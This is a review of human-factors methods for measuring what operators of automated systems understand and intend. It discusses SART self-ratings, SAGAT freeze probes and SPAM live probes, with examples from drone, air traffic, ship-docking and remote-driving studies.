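# Measuring What Operators of Autonomous Systems Understand and Intend

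## What is measured, and why asking is hard

In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Drone crews, drivers of cars that steer themselves and staff in power-plant control rooms all work this way. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tried to measure what these operators understand and what they intend. Nobody can observe either directly, so every measure is an inference from something else, such as an answer, a rating or an eye movement.

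The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed American drone that a pilot and a sensor operator manage from the ground. Its software includes an autopilot, an auto-router, sensor tracking and health monitoring (Schneider, 2020, *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*). Suppose the aircraft is flying to watch a road junction when the auto-router plots a new route that bends north, and the autopilot follows it. The pilot looks at the screen and leaves the new route in place.

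A researcher standing behind the pilot might want to know what the pilot thinks is happening: where the aircraft is, why it turned and when it will now arrive. The researcher might also want to know how the pilot thinks the router works, and whether the pilot expects it to return to the old path once the weather clears. The researcher might also ask what the pilot wants done and how, such as arriving soon, with fuel to spare or unseen. Almost any answer to these questions is consistent with the pilot leaving the route alone.

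### Awareness, mental models and intent

Situation awareness is the pilot's understanding of what is happening at a given moment and what will happen next. Nearly everyone who measures it starts from the engineer Mica Endsley's three-level model. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, level 2 is comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates the levels with an air traffic controller, who perceives each aircraft's identity and position, understands where each one is heading and what the weather implies, and projects whether two courses will cross. Situation awareness covers only the information that matters for the task, so it doesn't require a pilot to recall the colour of a menu bar.

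*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that some researchers regard situation awareness as a mere label for many different mental activities, while others locate it in the whole system of people, tools and displays rather than in one person's head. Such disagreements affect how researchers measure awareness. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, explains that researchers who think of awareness as a process will want to record how people gather information, while those who think of it as a product will want to test what people know. Most existing techniques follow Endsley and test the product.

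Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, defined mental models as the mechanisms by which people describe what a system is for, explain how it functions and predict what it will do. The pilot's mental model of the router carries over from one flight to the next, while the pilot's awareness of the current situation changes from minute to minute. Some writers also use "mental model" for that awareness, which blurs a useful distinction.

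An operator can know the current state of a situation but misunderstand what it means, as happened in an incident from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. A three-engine airliner was levelling off at 41,000 feet when its crew had to shut down an engine. They told the controller that they needed 24,000 feet. The controller cleared them to 37,000 and refused to clear them lower because there was other traffic at 35,000. The crew and the controller largely agreed on the airliner's position and altitude. But the controller had often heard that this type could "fly all day" on two engines, and so treated the request as routine, while the crew knew that the aircraft could not stay at that height on two engines. A quiz on positions and altitudes would have missed this misunderstanding, because the controller would have answered every question correctly.

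The drone pilot could make the same kind of mistake by reading the storm, heading and fuel correctly but still expecting the router to return the drone to its old path, which it will never do. Projection draws on the pilot's mental model of the machine, so a wrong answer to a level 3 question may mean that the pilot missed a fact, or that the pilot knew all the facts but misunderstood how the machine behaves.

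Intent is what the operator means to achieve, and Schneider divides it into why, what and how. In his example, the why is a crew's mission to watch a target. The what is a series of sub-goals: find the target, identify it, set up a surveillance pattern, keep the target in view and report. How the crew should do this depends on the circumstances. If the adversary can detect the aircraft, they might fly fast to survive, at a height and distance that still show enough detail in a single pass. If the adversary is less capable, they might fly slowly to save fuel and watch for longer, staying just far enough away that nobody is likely to see or hear them. The mission and sub-goals are the same in both cases, but the priorities, which Schneider calls quality goals, are different.

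Most of the intent-estimation systems that Schneider reviewed try to infer what a person intends, such as their next action or destination. They leave out a good deal, including how the person weighs competing goals. Our pilot may see the situation correctly, predict perfectly what the router will do and still dislike the detour, because it saves fuel but leaves less time over the junction.

### Why supervisors are hard to measure

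A pilot who flies by hand gives a researcher steady evidence, since each movement of the stick responds to something the pilot has noticed. A supervisor of an automated aircraft may touch nothing for an hour. If the aircraft takes a detour, the supervisor may do nothing because they understand and approve of it, or because they haven't noticed it. The supervisor is still responsible for where the aircraft goes and must take over when the automation fails, which is when a misunderstanding does the most harm.

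Operators may also understand less when they watch a system do a task than when they do it themselves. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which comprehension, the second level of awareness, was lower under full automation than under partial automation or none.

Green and colleagues advise against assuming that a crew whose mission went well knew what was going on, because good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. Salmon and colleagues note that an expert can get by with a poor picture of the situation, while a novice with an excellent picture can still lack the skill to use it. In supervisory work, competent automation can also produce a good result whatever the supervisor believes.

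Workload is no better as a stand-in for awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles in a space station inspection task. Across the group, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But in half of the participants, awareness was correlated with only one of the two workload measures (the person's own rating or performance on a secondary task), and in another 30% it was correlated with neither.

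Designers want better evidence than this because they have to show that a new display or new automation helps. According to Green and colleagues, American military systems are commonly required to maintain or improve awareness, yet testers have no standard way to check this, and the final operational test is the last chance to find a problem before the system goes into wide use. Salmon and colleagues suggest that poor awareness of one's own and enemy forces may contribute to friendly fire, which they say caused 35 of the 146 US casualties in the first Gulf War.

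Trainers use the measures for a different purpose, to choose exercises that suit each operator. A novice who notices everything an expert does but fails to put the information together needs different exercises from one who habitually overlooks a gauge. Experts need checking too, because their expectations can lead them to miss or misread contrary information.

People who assign responsibility for the use of weapons also need to know what operators understood. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard, its officers had mistaken the plane for a hostile aircraft. Accounts of the disaster place the error in that identification rather than in the decision to fire that followed from it, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to blame the officers, their training or their displays. Weapons that select their own targets make this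 more urgent, and *Operator Decision-Making in the Deployment of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) covers research on the people who deploy them. Moens and colleagues relay a warning that investigators can, in hindsight, accuse an operator of having "lost" awareness when the cause lay in how the whole system passed information around.

### What a good measure has to do

Four properties of measures come up throughout this field. The first is validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. If a researcher quizzes a pilot an hour after landing, a high score may reflect a good memory more than a good understanding of the situation during the flight. Predictive validity, a special form of validity, is how well a score predicts performance on the task.

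A measure is reliable if it gives similar results under the same conditions. If two instructors watch the same recording of a crew, and one gives it five points for awareness while the other gives it two, the score depends on the instructor. A reliable measure can still be invalid, because it may consistently reflect something other than what it is meant to measure.

Sensitivity is a measure's ability to detect a difference that should be there. Suppose a new display shows how far the drone can fly on its remaining fuel. If the test questions are so easy that pilots with the old display also answer all of them correctly, the test will miss a real improvement.

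Intrusion is any change that the measurement causes in the operator's performance, workload or thinking. A pilot asked "How much fuel is left?" will look at the gauge, and may well keep checking it for the rest of the flight. From then on, the researcher is measuring awareness that the question helped create.

Few techniques have passed a serious test on all four counts. Salmon and colleagues observe that many go through one initial validation study and then disappear, while researchers keep using the methods they know, often ones they developed themselves.

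### Four families of measures

Moens and colleagues gathered fourteen systematic reviews, together covering at least 477 studies, and found 38 distinct tools for measuring situation awareness. They sorted the tools into four families: self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures. In self-ratings, operators judge their own situation awareness, usually on a scale after the task.

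Observer ratings usually come from an expert who watches the operator and scores behaviour. On one scale for infantry platoon leaders, the observer rates 28 behaviours from one to five. The method disturbs nobody and works in the field, but the observer sees only behaviour and has to guess at the awareness behind it. Hospital studies suggest that this is hard. Raters using a common scale for surgeons agreed well about some other skills but poorly about situation awareness. A drone pilot who sits still and watches a screen shows an observer even less behaviour to judge from.

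A probe is a question with a right answer. The researcher asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher, and scores the reply against a reference answer from the simulator's records or from experts who know the full situation. In a freeze probe, the researcher first stops the simulation and usually hides the displays (SAGAT is the best-known technique). In a live probe, the task continues and the displays stay visible. Probes have the strongest evidence of validity among the four families, but they take a lot of work to prepare. Someone must first interview experts to work out which decisions the job involves and what information each decision needs. Different jobs also need different questions, so those written for a drone crew can't be reused for an air traffic controller.

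Physiological measures include eye tracking, heart rate and the electrical activity of the brain. They run continuously and require nothing of the operator. However, they measure awareness only indirectly, and they also respond to workload, stress and even the lighting in the room. Eye tracking mainly measures level 1, and even that unreliably, since people can fixate on an object without taking it in. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or one of its variants, four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure.

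All four families were developed in research on situation awareness. To measure mental models, researchers more often ask people to predict what a machine will do or to rate how closely certain concepts are related, and to measure intent they may ask people to rank their priorities.

### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

The most popular self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which began as a tool for pilots. After the task the operator rates ten aspects of it on a scale from one to seven: how familiar, unstable, complex and variable the situation was, how much information there was and how good it was, and how alert, focused and concentrated the operator felt, with how much mental capacity to spare. A shorter version has three ratings, for the demands on attention, the supply of attention and understanding. Users normally combine them as follows:

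score = understanding − (demand − supply)

A pilot who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 gets a SART score of 3. If demand falls to 3 and the other two ratings stay the same, the score doubles to 6, even though the pilot reports the same understanding. This is why critics often say that SART largely measures workload.

A more basic problem with all self-ratings is that people do not know what they have missed. A pilot who never saw the fuel warning will honestly report a clear picture of the situation. Operators also give these ratings after the event, when they know how it turned out. After a success they tend to remember having understood the situation well, even if probes during the task would have shown otherwise, and after a failure they may rate themselves too low.

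Comparisons with probes support this. In the reviews that Moens and colleagues collected, some studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. None of the fourteen reviews reported evidence that SART is reliable. SART is a slightly better predictor of overall mission performance, a relationship that Green and colleagues describe as significant but weak. Military testers nevertheless use surveys more than any other method, because a questionnaire costs little, needs hardly any preparation and does not disrupt the mission.

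When operators rate their own understanding, they seem to report mostly how sure they feel. One study used QUASA, a technique in which people judge statements about the situation true or false and then rate their confidence in each answer. People with higher SART scores tended to be more confident in those answers but less accurate. Confidence is still worth measuring, because a supervisor who is sure of a mistaken understanding of the situation has little reason to check it. But detecting the mistake requires a question with a right answer.

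## Freezing the simulation to ask questions: SAGAT

A freeze probe stops a simulation to ask such questions. The best-known is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Endsley developed it in the 1980s at the aircraft maker Northrop, where she used it to compare fighter cockpit displays. Others have since adapted it for air traffic control, ships, cars and nuclear power plants.

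The "global" in SAGAT means that the questions cover everything the operator needs to know for the task, so operators can't prepare by watching one gauge.

### Deciding what to ask

The expert interviews that precede the probes follow a method called goal-directed task analysis. The analyst asks what operators are trying to achieve rather than which controls they use. The analyst then breaks each goal into sub-goals and decisions, and lists what each decision requires at each of the three levels of awareness.

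*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) reports such an analysis with eight pilots on the St Lawrence river in Canada, where incoming ships must take a local pilot aboard. In interviews of one to two hours, the pilots, who averaged about 14 years' experience, described how they dock at a wharf at right angles to the river. The researchers played a recording of a docking to help the pilots remember, and showed them drafts of the analysis to correct. The final version had 8 main goals, 50 sub-goals and decisions, and 116 items of information: 80 at level 1, 26 at level 2 and 10 at level 3.

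To turn into the basin, for example, a pilot needs to know the ship's position and speed and the force of the wind and current, which is level 1. At level 2 the pilot needs to know how much the wind and current are making the ship drift, and how far its speed is from the desired speed. At level 3 the pilot needs to forecast the ship's speed and position at the turn.

A researcher can then turn each item into a question. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, repeat Endsley's requirements that each question matter to the task, be clearly worded, and have an answer that can be marked right or wrong without dispute. Most SAGAT questions ask for a number, a mark on a scale or map, or a choice from a short list. The researcher also needs to choose the mix of levels deliberately, because about 70% of questions drawn at random from the docking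 list would be about level 1 and very few would test forecasting.

### From the freeze to the score

Endsley's instructions for running a freeze appear in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Operators first practise, usually with three to five trial freezes, until they are comfortable with the questions. The researcher tells them to treat the questions as secondary to the task. Freezes come at random times, but at least a minute apart and never in the first three to five minutes, because operators need time to build up a picture of the situation.

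When the simulation freezes, every display goes blank. If several people share the simulation, they all stop and answer at the same time, without talking to each other. The computer usually presents a random selection of the questions, since there is rarely time for all of them. Operators should guess if they are unsure, because they also act on assumptions in real work. The simulation resumes after a set time, often two minutes, even if operators haven't answered every question.

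One goal of the drone pilot whose auto-router has plotted a detour around a storm is to keep the road junction under watch. A sub-goal is to get there with enough fuel to stay for two hours, so the pilot must decide whether to accept the detour or override it. An analyst might derive the six questions below from that decision. In this example, the simulation freezes while the drone is rounding the storm, and the pilot wrongly believes the router will soon steer back to the old path.

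| Question | Level | Reference answer | Accepted as correct | Pilot's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the drone's altitude? | 1 | 18,400 feet | Within 500 feet | 18,000 feet | 1 |
| How much fuel is left? | 1 | 46% | Within 5 points | 60% | 0 |
| Why is the drone on its present route: original plan, weather, traffic or closed airspace? | 2 | Weather | Exact match | Weather | 1 |
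| Can it watch the junction for two hours and land with its fuel reserve intact? | 2 | No | Exact match | Yes | 0 |
| In how many minutes will it reach the junction? | 3 | 22 | Within 3 minutes | 14 | 0 |
| Will its next turn be to the left or the right? | 3 | Left | Exact match | Right | 0 |

The simulator's records contain the altitude, the fuel and the router's reason for the detour. An expert who can see all the data works out the answer to the question about the two-hour watch. To answer the last two questions, the researcher can let a copy of the simulation keep running without interference and see what the drone does.

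The third column from the right holds the tolerance bands. Endsley gives the example of accepting a ground speed estimate within 10 miles per hour of the true figure. The width of a band should depend on how much error the task can tolerate. Almost any answer about altitude would be correct under a band of 5,000 feet, while a band of 50 feet would penalise errors that don't matter for a drone with no other aircraft nearby.

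The wording of a question can reveal answers. If the third question were "Why did the router change the route?", a pilot who had missed the detour would learn about it from the question, and might then answer the others differently. Including "original plan" among the choices avoids this.

The pilot answers two of the six questions correctly, but the pattern of errors is more useful than the total. The pilot overestimates the fuel and so gets the question about the two-hour watch wrong. Both wrong forecasts come from believing that the drone will return to its old path. A clearer fuel display might fix the first problem, but the second needs training in how the router works or a display that shows the route ahead.

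One freeze is not enough to establish any of this, since a pilot who guesses will get a two-way choice right half the time. Researchers therefore collect many answers to each question and compare how often operators are right with, say, an old display and a new one. They score unanswered questions as wrong and leave out questions that were never asked. Because each answer is either right or wrong, Endsley recommends using a test suited to such data, like the chi-square test, or applying a mathematical correction before an analysis of variance. Researchers now often use mixed models, which also account for several answers coming from the same person.

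Collier and Follesø, also writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, describe a version for nuclear control rooms that is scored differently. Operators say whether a reading, such as the water level in a vessel, has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Reporting a real change counts as a hit, and overlooking one counts as a miss. Reporting a change that did not happen counts as a false alarm, and reporting no change when there was none counts as a correct rejection. This scoring distinguishes operators who can tell whether a reading has changed from those who report a change for every reading.

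### Do operators forget, and does the pause disturb them?

A freeze could fail if operators forget the situation before they finish answering, or if the interruption changes how they perform afterwards. Endsley tested both possibilities in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), and also described the experiments in a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*. The participants were former military fighter pilots, who flew simulated battles of two aircraft against four at Northrop.

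In the memory experiment, two teams of six pilots flew a total of 15 battles. Each battle stopped once, at a random moment, and all six pilots answered 26 questions in random order. The same question could therefore come up soon after the freeze for one pilot and several minutes later for another. If pilots were relying on short-term memory, their errors should have grown after 30 to 60 seconds.

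Endsley could score only ten of the questions against the simulator's records, including those on altitude, airspeed, heading, fuel and weapons. For each, she plotted the size of the error against the time since the freeze. None of the lines had a slope significantly different from zero, even though some answers came five or six minutes after the freeze.

With about 90 answers to each question, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a trend only if elapsed time accounted for at least about 8% of the variation in error. It could have missed a slight decline, but a steep one is unlikely because none of the ten questions showed a trend. The conditions also favoured recall, since the participants were experts recalling facts that mattered to them, had practised answering in 18 earlier battles, and did nothing during the pause except answer questions. Most of the ten questions concerned level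 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long people retain their understanding or forecasts.

A pause also gives people time to think. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, distinguishes the momentary awareness an operator has under pressure from the reflective awareness someone can reach with time to think. A good measure should not confuse the two. Errors in Endsley's experiment did not shrink with time either, so the pilots do not seem to have worked out better answers as they waited. But thinking helps little with a question about altitude, whereas it could help a good deal in judging whether a drone has enough fuel for a two-hour watch, which a pilot may never have considered until the researcher asked.

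The interruption experiment used 25 pilots in five teams of six, with some pilots serving on more than one team. They flew 90 battles with freezes and 30 without. The battles with freezes had one, two or three of them, each lasting 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes, and every combination of number and length occurred equally often. The battle resumed after each freeze, and Endsley counted the aircraft each side lost.

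She found no significant difference between battles with and without freezes, either in enemy aircraft shot down (χ² = 5.97, with 4 degrees of freedom) or in the team's own losses (χ² = 0.05, with 2 degrees of freedom). Neither the number of freezes nor their length made a significant difference. The effect of length on enemy aircraft shot down came closest to significance (F = 2.16, p ≈ 0.10), but performance did not get steadily worse as the freezes got longer. When the simulation resumed, some pilots continued the sentence the freeze had interrupted.

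Endsley warns that it is hard to prove that something has no effect, but her chapter contains no power calculation. By a rough calculation, a standard test with 90 battles in one group and 30 in the other would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about one time in three, and a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about five times in six. These figures understate the chance of a miss, because they treat the battles as independent when the same five teams flew all of them. The experiment makes a large disturbance unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

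Endsley recognised another weakness. Human pilots flew on both sides and all of them stopped together, so a pause that harmed everyone equally might not have changed the score. In a later experiment, reported in Garland and Endsley's volume, six former fighter pilots each flew alone against four computer-controlled aircraft. Of the 90 missions they flew in all, a third had no freeze and the pilots knew it, a third had no freeze but the pilots expected one, and a third had a freeze that the pilots expected.

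The six pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions (p = 0.86). They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). These results answer the concern about human opponents and suggest that expecting a freeze does not greatly harm performance, though a sample this small cannot rule out a small effect. When a study also measures performance, Endsley advises running up to half the trials without freezes, so that researchers can check each study for disturbance from the freezes.

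### Freezing a room with a robot in it

Researchers can sometimes freeze a physical task if they control everything that moves. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, did this with a four-legged robot in a room of about 9 by 7 metres, filled with tables, chairs and boxes to imitate a collapsed building. The robot went ahead to find places that needed attention, and a participant followed, solving a word puzzle at each place.

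Fifteen participants wore augmented-reality glasses that showed the robot's position and planned path over the real room, along with a small map. Another fifteen got the same information from a map on a phone. The phone group also wore the glasses so that the researchers could track both groups' eyes and question them in the same way.

The researchers froze the task three times, always while the participant was walking between puzzles. The glasses went white, the participant stood still and the robot stopped. Each time, the participant answered three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot, with one question in each set for each level of awareness.

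| Subject and level | First freeze: a remote-control car crosses the path | Second freeze: an obstacle hangs ahead | Third freeze: a person walks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, 1 | Which way was the car moving? | Was there an obstacle at head height? | Was someone entering the area? |
| Surroundings, 2 | Was it heading for your path? | Did your path lead under it? | What was the person doing? |
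| Surroundings, 3 | Would it cross ahead of you or behind? | Would you have to duck? | What would the person reach first? |
| Robot, 1 | Where was it, relative to you? | Was it in the other half of the room? | Which way was it moving? |
| Robot, 2 | Was it getting nearer or farther away? | Which of you was closer to the next task? | Was it heading for an area with active task markers? |
| Robot, 3 | Could it hit you if you stood still? | Where would it go next? | Where would it go next? |

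The glasses helped people perceive the robot, but did not help them understand what it was doing or predict what it would do. They also did not improve awareness of the surroundings at any level. Eye tracking suggested a reason, since both groups spent about 30% of their fixation time on the physical room. People with glasses spent much less time looking at their map than the others spent looking at the phone, but they spent the time they saved looking at the graphics.

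A single total would have hidden this pattern, which is a good reason to separate questions by subject and level. But the evidence that the glasses helped people perceive the robot is weak. When Qu and colleagues tested the three relevant questions separately, only the first showed a significant difference. On that question, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, against 7 of the 15 with phones. Their chi-square test gave a p value of 0.02. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives 0.05, and neither value is corrected for testing several questions.

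The other two questions about perceiving the robot also had faults. The researchers judged the second too easy, and at the third freeze the robot was close enough to hear. The first question about the surroundings revealed that there had been a car, which someone might have missed. Because each person answered each question only once, the study produced only 15 answers per question in each group.

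### Who decides what is worth knowing?

A SAGAT score depends on what the researcher thought to ask. An operator who has noticed that the road is getting icy gets no credit for it if no question mentions ice. This is a particular problem for new jobs such as the remote operation of driverless cars. When a car cannot proceed, perhaps because a worker is directing traffic by hand around a building site, a remote operator may have to take over and quickly make sense of an unfamiliar scene from a video feed. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argued that ready-made questions assume researchers already know what awareness consists of in this job.

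They therefore asked people to describe what they saw in their own words. Ten British drivers watched eight silent videos filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. After each video, they said what was happening when it stopped and what would happen next. The researchers sorted more than 8,000 words of answers into six themes for the present and four for the future. The road made up 30% of what people mentioned about the present, and their own next actions 43% of what they mentioned about the future.

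Participants also speculated about what others were thinking. One hoped that a pedestrian would not daydream and step out, and others inferred that a delivery van would keep stopping because its driver was looking for an address. Participants mixed the levels of awareness as well, including forecasts when they described the present.

Mutzenich and colleagues argued that SAGAT would miss some useful remarks. They wrote that a driver who reported expecting no hazard would score zero, because that answer includes no object or event. Researchers using SAGAT might also ask for the car's speed, but not whether the driver thought it was too fast.

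SAGAT can avoid both omissions. "No hazard" can be the right answer to a question, and in the nuclear version operators explicitly get credit for noticing that nothing has changed. The Canadian docking analysis included the gap between the ship's actual speed and the speed the pilot wanted, which is very close to asking whether the ship is going too fast. Both examples suggest that the omissions come from poorly chosen questions. Goal-directed task analysis is meant to produce better ones by basing them on what people who do the job need to know to make decisions, rather than on a researcher's hunch. The docking pilots used two different manoeuvres when coming downstream, but Haffaci and colleagues found that they had the same main goals and needed similar information, so the analysis did not just record one pilot's habits.

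This reply works best for an established job with experts to interview, and a job as new as remote driving has few. Even experts can report only what they remember and can put into words. The pandemic kept Haffaci and colleagues from watching the pilots at work, and they acknowledge that their interviews may have missed knowledge that pilots use without thinking. All eight pilots were also highly experienced, and novices may attend to different things. Interviews about ordinary work also won't produce questions about events that nobody has foreseen.

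Free description has a serious weakness too, because people may notice things they don't mention. One participant mentioned 90% less than another after watching the same videos, and Mutzenich and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect how people talk. Some participants never mentioned the rear-view picture in a given video, but they may still have looked at it. People also made errors that only a comparison with the facts can expose. One said that he had indicated before pulling out, which the video did not show, and others misjudged the car's speed.

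Mutzenich and colleagues concede that direct questions can bring out knowledge that people would not volunteer, and they plan to write new questions from their themes. For a new job, it seems right to let people describe the scene freely first, then ask people with some experience which details affect decisions, and only then settle on the questions.

### Common faults in use

Many studies stop the task too few times. Endsley found 30 to 60 answers per question for each design adequate when the same people used every design. With fewer, chance has too much influence on the score. Fracker expresses this as a ratio:

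reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

Averaging more answers reduces the share of error in an operator's score. Suppose a single answer has a reliability of 0.2, which is low but plausible for a right-or-wrong question. The standard formula for lengthening a test then gives a reliability of 0.43 for the average of three comparable answers and 0.83 for the average of twenty. A study with three freezes may still detect a large difference between groups, but it is a poor basis for judging an individual operator.

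Some researchers save all their questions for the end of the trial, which is easier and doesn't interrupt the trial. But by then operators may have forgotten an earlier misunderstanding because events have corrected it. Our drone pilot, for instance, will discover the mistake about the router as soon as the drone turns left, and would answer a question about the router correctly after landing. Linkov and Vanžura report that SAGAT detects differences between experimental conditions better when the questions come at random times than when they all come at the end.

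A single pooled score can hide the effect a designer most needs to know about, because gains in one kind of awareness can cancel out losses in another. In one of Endsley's earlier studies, which she mentions in Gilson and colleagues' volume, a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of altitude but worsened their awareness of distance and direction.

Fracker, however, advises using sums or averages where possible, because the difference between two related scores is much less reliable than either score alone. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Researchers who want to compare levels or questions therefore need more answers than those who want only a total, and they should decide in advance which comparisons matter. Otherwise they may explain a pattern that arose by chance.

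Endsley found that when freezes always came at certain times or after certain events, participants worked out the pattern and could study their displays just beforehand. Operators can also prepare if every question concerns the device being tested. In a trial of a new altitude display, pilots who know that the researcher cares about altitude will watch the altimeter, and the display will appear to work even if they have only shifted their attention from something else. If a study must ask about a particular topic at every freeze, Endsley recommends mixing in random questions about the rest of the task.

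### Why live operations rarely allow a freeze

An aircraft cannot pause in flight while its pilot answers questions, and blanking a remote driver's screen in traffic would be dangerous. Linkov and Vanžura consider probes useful for remotely driven cars on a closed circuit but unsuitable for public roads. Even a safe pause may spoil the exercise. Green and colleagues explain that operational tests of military equipment are supposed to resemble combat, and that stopping to answer questions makes them less realistic. They suggest running a separate session in a simulator, or an excursion of less than a day in which some participants carry out a more restricted mission with pauses.

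Scoring is also harder outside a simulator, because a live exercise may have no complete record of where every vehicle was at the moment of the freeze to check the answers against. Even in the laboratory, 11 of the 26 questions in Endsley's memory experiment went unscored because the simulator had not supplied the necessary data.

Endsley suggests that a researcher might question one pilot in flight while another takes the controls, but only with extreme caution. Other researchers filmed a nuclear control room at work, then played the recording to people who had not been there and froze it to ask questions. This method is safe and easy to repeat, but as Endsley points out in Garland and Endsley's volume, someone watching a recording may not have the same awareness as someone running the plant.

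## Measuring without stopping the task: air traffic controllers and drone crews

A live probe leaves the displays on, so the operator can look up the answer. Most people then get most answers right, and the researcher can learn more from how long they take than from their accuracy.

### How SPAM works

The best-known live-probe technique is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). Francis Durso and his colleagues tested chess players with it in 1995. Questions about the current position separated good players from novices, but only questions about the future of the game separated masters from intermediate players. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) then applied the method to air traffic control.

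The researcher first prompts the operator to find out whether they are ready for a question. For a controller, the prompt can be a ringing telephone line, which is already part of the job. For an airline pilot, it can come from a copilot who is working with the researcher. The operator deals with anything urgent and then accepts. The researcher then asks the question and measures the time until the operator answers.

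Each question therefore shows how long the operator took to accept it, whether they answered correctly, and how long they took to answer. Strybel, Vu and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing* that users of SPAM treat a slow acceptance as a sign of high workload. A quick, correct answer is treated as a sign of good awareness, because the operator either remembered the fact or knew where to find it.

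In Durso's theory, knowing where to look is part of awareness. A controller does not need to memorise a call sign printed on the radar screen, but does need to find it at once when the aircraft must turn. SAGAT blanks the screen, so it does not measure this ability. Durso and colleagues point out that controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that would normally be in front of them.

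A SAGAT question might be about an aircraft's altitude, while a SPAM question is more likely to be about which of two aircraft is higher. Supporters of SPAM think that controllers think about traffic in these relative terms.

A drone's auto-router has plotted a detour around a storm, and a researcher asks the pilot whether the next turn will be left or right. A pilot who has followed the detour says "left" within two seconds. Another has lost track of the route but knows which page shows it, and says "left" after five. A third opens three wrong pages and takes fifteen. Both slower pilots might fail under SAGAT, while SPAM ranks all three. But a pilot who believes the drone will return to its old path may wrongly say "right" in one second without checking. Response time is meaningful only when the answer is correct, so researchers have to look at speed and accuracy together.

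### Twelve instructors at the radar

Durso and colleagues tested whether any measure of awareness could predict controllers' performance beyond what their workload predicts. They recruited twelve instructors from the American aviation authority's training centre in Oklahoma City, who averaged almost 19 years in air traffic control. Each instructor handled five simulated 30-minute scenarios. In three of them, the researchers measured awareness by SPAM, SAGAT or SART, the self-rating technique, and rotated the methods so that none was tied to one scenario.

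For each of these scenarios, an expert helped write six questions with two possible answers each. Three were about the present, such as which of two flights was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two flights would get in each other's way. In the SPAM scenario, the instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up the telephone and about 4 more to answer.

The researchers also measured performance in two ways. An expert watched each instructor and marked 27 aspects of the work as satisfactory or not. The expert also counted the control actions the instructor still had to take when the scenario ended, since an efficient controller leaves fewer. The two measures were largely unrelated, with correlations of −0.05, −0.47, 0.14 and 0.11 in four scenarios.

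Instructors who answered more of SPAM's questions about the present correctly got better marks from the expert, and this score together with a rating of mental demand accounted for 53% of the variation in the marks. Instructors who answered questions about the future faster left fewer actions undone, but answer time accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the number left undone, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p < 0.14).

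Instructors who answered more SAGAT questions about the future correctly left fewer actions undone, as expected, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly left more undone. The four instructors who did well only on the present left 24 actions undone on average, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on the future. Durso and colleagues suggest that a controller can attend to the present at the expense of the future. If so, a score that pooled both kinds of question would be misleading here too.

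The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. Doing well meant answering at least two of three questions correctly, which someone guessing would do half the time. The analysis also selected predictors from a list of workload ratings and awareness scores, admitting any with a p value below 0.15. With ten unrelated predictors, at least one would qualify by chance about 80% of the time. Strybel and colleagues report that Durso's group later found more support among novice controllers, whose SPAM answer times predicted performance even after allowing for general cognitive skills. Pooled results from many studies are a better guide than one experiment of this size.

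### When a busy operator postpones the question

The ready prompt is meant to keep workload out of the awareness score. Suppose two drone pilots get a prompt at the same moment. One has nothing to do, accepts after 1 second and then searches the menus for 9 seconds before answering. The other is talking to a controller, accepts after 12 seconds and answers in 3. Timed from acceptance, the busy pilot gets the better awareness score, with 3 seconds against 9. Timed from the prompt, the idle pilot would get the better score, with 10 seconds against 15.

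Workload can still affect the score. The busy pilot answered 12 seconds later than the researcher had planned, after finishing the call and perhaps glancing over the displays again, so the answer describes a calmer moment than intended. If unaccepted prompts lapse, the data will be missing the busiest moments, when awareness may be worst. Operators who have accepted a prompt may also still be watching something else, which lengthens their answer time even if they know where to look.

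A guide to the technique, *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, responds to the objection that SPAM may measure spare capacity more than awareness by saying that the method treats awareness as knowing where to find information. This justifies leaving the displays on, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish an operator who can't find the answer from one who hasn't had time to look.

Acceptance time also depends on more than workload. In Durso's study, the instructors who took longest to answer the telephone had also caught the most errors planted in an earlier scenario, such as a pilot reading back an instruction incorrectly. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers who concentrate on the present are reluctant to turn away from it, in which case a slow answer may be a sign of vigilance.

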